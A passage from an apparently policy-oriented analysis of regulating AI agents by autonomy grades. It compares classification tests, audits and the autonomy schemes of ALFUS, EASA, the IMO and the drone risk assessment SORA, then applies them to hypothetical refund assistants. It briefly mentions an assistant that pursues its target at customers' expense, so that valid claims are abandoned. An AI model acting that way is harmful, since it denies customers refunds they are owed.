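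The first index excluded IBM's watsonx as insufficiently agentic, and the second included it. The criteria had changed in between, and the product may have gained new functions, so the two teams could both have been right. The example illustrates how a company's status under a law could change when drafters revise a definition.

Research teams also use different tests. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) counts a publicly available, interactive system as agentic if it uses multi-step workflows and calls tools or executes actions. Staufer and colleagues also require a system to have write access to a computer and to handle a range of related tasks. Configuration B would pass the first test if it were open to the public. It would probably fail the second because it handles only refunds, even though it pays out money without approval.

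Caban's results suggest that the wording of a test matters more than whether it has two classes or five. Assessors would probably agree about whether a scaffold runs any command without confirmation, because they can check the code. They would probably disagree more about whether a goal is "multistep" or human involvement is "minimal". A yes-or-no label that uses such terms has the same measurement problem as a graded scheme, but at one boundary instead of several.

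### Coarse tiers, observable facts and audits

Using fewer tiers should lead to fewer mistakes and disputes, but each dispute would involve more money. Suppose systems are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the standard error is again 5. A single threshold would put about 4% of systems on the wrong side, while thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80 would put about 16% in the wrong tier. If crossing each of the four thresholds adds $250,000 in costs and crossing the single threshold adds $1 million, the average cost wrongly imposed or avoided is $40,000 per system in both cases.

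Yes-or-no labels may not improve agreement much. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three people read 156 scenarios and chose one of four labels for what an AI agent should do, such as act, ask or refuse. Alpha, which measures their agreement, was 0.44. Reducing the four labels to acting or not acting raised it only to 0.54. In Caban's study, reducing the types of statistical mistake to "correct" or "incorrect" raised alpha only from 0.54 to 0.55. Both two-way alphas are far below 0.80.

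Observable facts are more promising triggers. A regulator could ask which commands run without approval, how much money the system can move in a day, how long it keeps notes and who can change these settings. The answers are in files, and the regulator can check most of them against the logs. The weakness is validity, because a setting may not have the expected effect. Im tested three safeguards on the customer-service agents, including one that checked the evidence before the agent changed a record. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in the cases Im traced, they had rejected valid requests because they did not receive the information they needed. A rule that gave credit for such a safeguard would have rewarded one that did not work.

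Self-assessment is inexpensive, but someone has to check the answers. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider shift from company self-reporting to outside verification. For refund assistants, a regulator could audit a random sample and fine companies for false answers. If a false answer saves a company $1 million in a year and the regulator audits 5% of companies annually, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make the false answer unprofitable on average, even if every audit detects it. If the false answer saves only $10,000, the fine has to exceed $200,000. Self-assessment therefore suits light duties, but heavy duties need an independent check before launch.

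Audits also work much better for facts than for scores. Suppose a company and an auditor both score a system honestly, each with a standard error of 5 points. Their scores will differ by more than 10 points about 16% of the time, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of dishonesty. By contrast, if the company declares a payment limit of $100 and the logs contain a $400 payment made without approval, the auditor has specific evidence that could support a prosecution.

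C's permissions and memory would not show how hard it pursues its target at customers' expense. The mixed design therefore uses C's stored notes to trigger a duty to test its behaviour. An error in that test could still mislead the retailer, but it would not affect whether the law applied.

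## What happened when other regulators graded autonomy

Besides the familiar levels for self-driving cars, public bodies have built scales for military robots, ships, drones and AI in aircraft. Some grade the machine, and others grade its planned use.

### Military robots and the ALFUS scores

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited people from more than 20 government organisations to agree on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the group's results. They point out that a washing machine runs a whole cycle without human help, yet nobody considers it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore has three axes:

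- Mission complexity includes time limits, precision, collaboration and how much the system has to find out for itself.
- Environmental complexity includes terrain, weather, moving objects and interference with signals.
- Human independence is how much of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting the system does itself.

The group described five of the eleven levels of human independence and left the rest for users to define.

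| Level | What the human does | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steers by remote control | Not stated |
| 1 | Makes the decisions and sets waypoints | 66% to 95% |
| 4 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36% to 65% |
| 7 | Sets strategic goals and receives reports | 6% to 35% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Close to zero |

To score a vehicle, an evaluator breaks its mission into subtasks, rates the smallest ones on several metrics for each axis, and averages the ratings to score each level above. In the worked example, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, so its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

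This isn't a true weighted average, because the formula divides by the number of metrics instead of the sum of the weights. Dividing by that sum, 2.2, gives 7.1. With the same weights, two perfect scores of 10 would give 11 under the published formula. Huang and colleagues had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. In the meantime, they allowed only weights of zero, to exclude a metric, or one, to include it.

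The group could not agree on other basic points either. It had not decided whether to measure the operator's mental workload, one of its metrics, by screens, mouse clicks or the time an operator could look away. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, so its score depends on the terrain the evaluator has in mind. Workshop participants often asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot if both act entirely alone. The group generally thought a single number for all three axes would be over-simplified.

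ALFUS was an engineering tool, so each military programme would have scored its own vehicles, and a score created no legal duty. Its terms were adopted more widely than its scoring method. Two ASTM standards drew on the terms, while the ALFUS group paused updates to its scoring software until it could agree on the metrics.

### Why the Defense Science Board wanted to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels. It objected to levels in general rather than to the details of ALFUS.

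Its main objection was that no single level of autonomy describes a vehicle's whole mission. A drone may keep itself on course while one person interprets its camera images and another decides where it goes next, so it can be at several levels at once. The division of work can also change at landing.

The Board also thought that autonomy levels had led to worse machines. Programmes aimed for higher levels, so developers concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected how it would work with its operators. The resulting designs worked badly in unexpected situations, and the armed forces had to add staff to compensate. The Board traced much of this to a misreading of the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment.

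The Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. They would ask which tasks the computer takes over from each rank of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how that division changes during the mission. They would also look for trade-offs, such as a planning program that gives the best answer in expected conditions but fails in unexpected ones. The department's autonomy specialists were still citing this framework three years later in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015).

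The Board was advising people who design and buy equipment, and a scale that misleads a designer might still work as a legal trigger. It also accepted that autonomy is a continuum, which is how Chan and colleagues view agenticness. Its evidence counts against giving a whole system one grade, but much less against assessing how independently the system performs each task. These approaches differ for the refund assistant in configuration B, which pays a $100 refund without approval but needs a clerk to approve one of $101.

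### AI levels in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI applications by how they share work with their users. At level 1, the AI assists a person, for example by pointing out other aircraft on a screen. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. EASA splits this level by whether the person directs the AI throughout or the two share some decisions. At level 3, which EASA calls "advanced automation", the user may be "either remotely present, or not present".

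A company seeking approval classifies its own application and has to justify the level to EASA. The level determines which objectives the company must meet. Slides that EASA presented in November 2025 mark objectives "L1+" or "L2+", meaning they apply from that level upwards. A company moving from level 1 to level 2 therefore keeps its existing objectives and gains new ones, many of them about how people and the AI work together. For instance, an AI that shares decisions with a pilot has to help both of them keep the same picture of the situation. EASA bases its demands on both the AI level and how critical the function is for safety.

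These levels began in guidance, which EASA is now turning into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which opened for three months of consultation in November 2025, covers "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", or levels 1 and 2, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to each part of aviation through a second proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

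Level 3 is at an earlier stage. It appears in the third issue of EASA's concept paper, and EASA (2026) still called that issue "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. The third issue also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules.

The scheme has therefore survived several years of drafting, but it has hardly begun to operate as law. It may already be affecting companies' plans. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a commentator who advises flight-training organisations to concentrate on level 1 for now, partly to build trust and partly because EASA's rules for approving higher levels are not ready. Interface hoped for this kind of restraint when it proposed making liability depend on an agent's level. Here, though, the restraint may come more from uncertainty about the rules than from the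 cost of complying with them.

EASA also has an advantage that most regulators of AI agents would lack. It grades a particular application, such as software that recognises a runway, and the manufacturer can't give that software a new task without going back to the agency. But a general-purpose agent such as Claude Code can assist a person and work alone in the same afternoon.

### How shipping moved from degrees to functions

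The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties between 2018 and 2021:

1. The ship automates some processes and supports decisions, but seafarers on board run it.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no seafarers on board.
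4. The ship's own operating system makes the decisions.

The degrees helped the IMO identify existing rules that assumed a crew was on board, but imposed no duties on shipowners. The scale also combined two separate facts, where the people are and whether the software decides, so it has no obvious place for a ship whose software navigates while a crew sleeps on board.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which replaced the degrees of autonomy with "modes of operation". The full text is in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A mode is the condition under which a ship's functions operate, whether autonomously or remotely, and with or without people on board. Some press coverage has missed the change. gCaptain, for example, writes that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy", but the Code's definitions contain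 no such degrees. They do still define an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree".

The owner has to list which functions are autonomous or remote, whether a person or software performs each one, who supervises it and from where. The list can differ between the open sea and the harbour. The Code applies to each autonomous or remote function separately, even if a crew on board handles everything else.

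The level of detail in an owner's application for approval should also be "proportional to the complexity, level of novelty and associated risk" of the ship, and riskier operations need more layers of protection. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, judges how much detail and protection are needed. The IMO thus removed the fixed grades but kept duties that increase with factors such as risk, and it added a yes-or-no entry test. A ship comes under the Code only if it has autonomous or remote functions and the flag state finds that the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient.

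The Code's preamble doesn't explain why the degrees were dropped. The change had begun by June 2023, when the IMO's safety committee agreed on "modes of operation" as a working term, according to IACS (2026), the association of bodies that inspect and classify ships. *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026), a commentary for the trade body Shipping Australia, offers a plausible explanation. One function on a ship can be autonomous while another is controlled remotely and a third needs a crew, and this arrangement can change during a voyage with the traffic, weather or connection quality. The Defense Science Board had made nearly the same argument about military drones.

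The Code limits autonomy more firmly than the degrees did. Every ship must have a human master who can intervene, and the responsible crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of a draft by the NUS Centre for International Law, argues that these requirements contradict the definition of "autonomous", which refers to action without human intervention. The requirements and the definition are compatible if a function may run without intervention while somebody supervises it. A ship that nobody supervises, the extreme version of degree four, would not comply.

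Nobody knows yet whether this approach works. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026). Until then, flag states will decide what counts as proportional, and two of them could ask for very different evidence from similar ships.

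### Grading a drone flight

Drone regulators have the most developed scheme, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published its first version in 2017 and version 2.5 in 2024. The operator works out the grade for a planned operation, and the national authority checks it before authorising the flights.

Suppose a company wants to carry blood samples between rural clinics by drone. The drone is 2.5 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres per second. The most crowded area on the route has 400 people per square kilometre, and the drone stays about 100 metres above the ground in uncontrolled airspace.

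The operator starts with the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below it. For a drone of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second, the class is 3 over areas with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. The class rises by one each time the population limit rises tenfold, so it is 4 below 50 people and 5 below 500. The blood-sample route is in class 5. A parachute lowers the class by one, to 4, if the operator has evidence that it cuts the chance of a fatal impact about tenfold.

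The air risk class measures the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, from *a* (very unlikely) to *d*. Low flights in uncontrolled airspace over the countryside are in class *b*. The operator then looks up the assurance level, from I to VI, in a table.

| Final ground risk class | Air risk *a* | Air risk *b* | Air risk *c* | Air risk *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
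| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The blood-sample flights are at level III. Above ground risk class 7, the operation needs the kind of certification that crewed aircraft have.

The assurance level determines how robustly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. At low robustness, the operator can usually declare that it meets an objective. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness generally requires an independent check. The next table gives four of the objectives.

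| Objective | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is competent | Low | Medium | High |
| Somebody maintains the drone properly | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The operator has tested its procedures | Medium | High | High |
| The design is safe and reliable | Not required | Low | Medium |

If the company keeps the same drone and software but extends the route to a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class is 6, or 5 with the parachute. The air risk rises to *c* because low airspace over towns is busier, and the assurance level becomes IV.

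SORA is a graded scheme, but agenticness has almost no role in it. Neither risk class depends on whether a pilot steers the drone or the drone follows its own plan. Autonomy does affect how the operator meets some of the objectives, such as those on human error.

Obligations under the drone rules still jump at each threshold, so operators have a strong incentive to stay just below it. But the cheapest way to do that is often to fly around a town or fit a parachute, which makes people safer. Population density is closely related to the harm the regulator wants to prevent, unlike the car weights Japan used to set its fuel-economy targets.

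### What the surviving schemes grade

| Scheme | What gets the grade | Who assigns it | What follows | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFUS | A vehicle on a mission in an environment | The programme's evaluators | No legal duty | Scoring unfinished in 2007; the Board rejected levels in 2012 |
| EASA's AI levels | An application and its relationship with its user | The applicant, subject to EASA's review | More objectives at each level | Moving from guidance into rules |
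| IMO's four degrees | A whole ship | The IMO, for its treaty review | No legal duty | Replaced by functions and modes |
| SORA | A planned operation | The operator, subject to the authority's review | Stronger evidence for 17 objectives | In use |

The two schemes that graded a whole machine or mission for general purposes did not become law. SORA, which grades the operation, became law, and the IMO moved in the same direction. This favours grading operations, but there are only four cases, and the schemes had different aims. The IMO's degrees served their intended purpose, and the MASS Code is too new to count as a success. EASA is the main counterexample, because its levels grade how independently the AI works and are still developing after several years, but each grade applies to one application with a known user.

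A narrow domain seems to have helped with measurement, but it wasn't enough alone. ALFUS was supposed to cover military, manufacturing, medical and rescue robots, and could not find common scales. SORA deals mainly with two accidents, a drone hitting somebody on the ground and a drone hitting an aircraft, so it can use metres, speeds and people per square kilometre. It also leaves out harms that would not fit, such as loss of privacy. Shipping is a narrow domain too, yet the MASS Code has no comparable formula and relies on flag states to judge each ship.

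### Applying this to software agents

For an agent with one job, a regulator could copy much of SORA. Payments can be measured in dollars, so a payment risk class could rise by one for each tenfold increase in the money an agent can move in a day without approval. If $100 a day were class 1, the refund assistants B and C, which can each pay out $10,000, would both be in class 3. A 24-hour delay during which the retailer could cancel any payment might lower the class by one, as the parachute does for a drone.

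This would measure the risk of wrong payments well but miss the valid claims that C's customers abandon. A regulator could add a class for the number of customers an agent deals with, but B and C would probably have the same number. The shipping approach would do somewhat better, because the retailer would have to list "deciding what evidence to ask for" as a function and state whether software performs it and who supervises it. That list would show an inspector where to look, but not how hard C pursues its target.

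Individual review is another obstacle, because no authority could spend months on every retailer's assistant, as a flag state can on a ship that costs tens of millions of dollars. Drone regulators partly solve this problem with predefined assessments. They assess a common type of flight in advance, so an operator only has to show that it meets the conditions. A regulator could publish a similar assessment for assistants that use a fixed list of tools, pay refunds of up to $100, and keep no notes between claims. B would qualify, but C would need its own assessment.

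The MASS Code also requires a new survey after major changes, including software updates that may affect a system's stability or security. If an operations centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review its assumptions. A retailer could follow the same rule when it changes its own settings, but would find it hard to do so for a rented model that the developer updates every few weeks.

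General-purpose agents fit these schemes worst. A drone operator can map a flight's route before take-off, and the authority can look up how many people live below it. When a user gives an agent a browser and asks it to "sort out my finances", the agent might compare savings accounts, cancel an insurance policy or sell shares, and it decides which only once it is running. To grade the operation in advance, a regulator would first have to require limits that the scaffold enforces, such as which sites the agent can log in to and how much it can spend. Without such limits, the regulator could only assume the worst operation the agent's tools allow.
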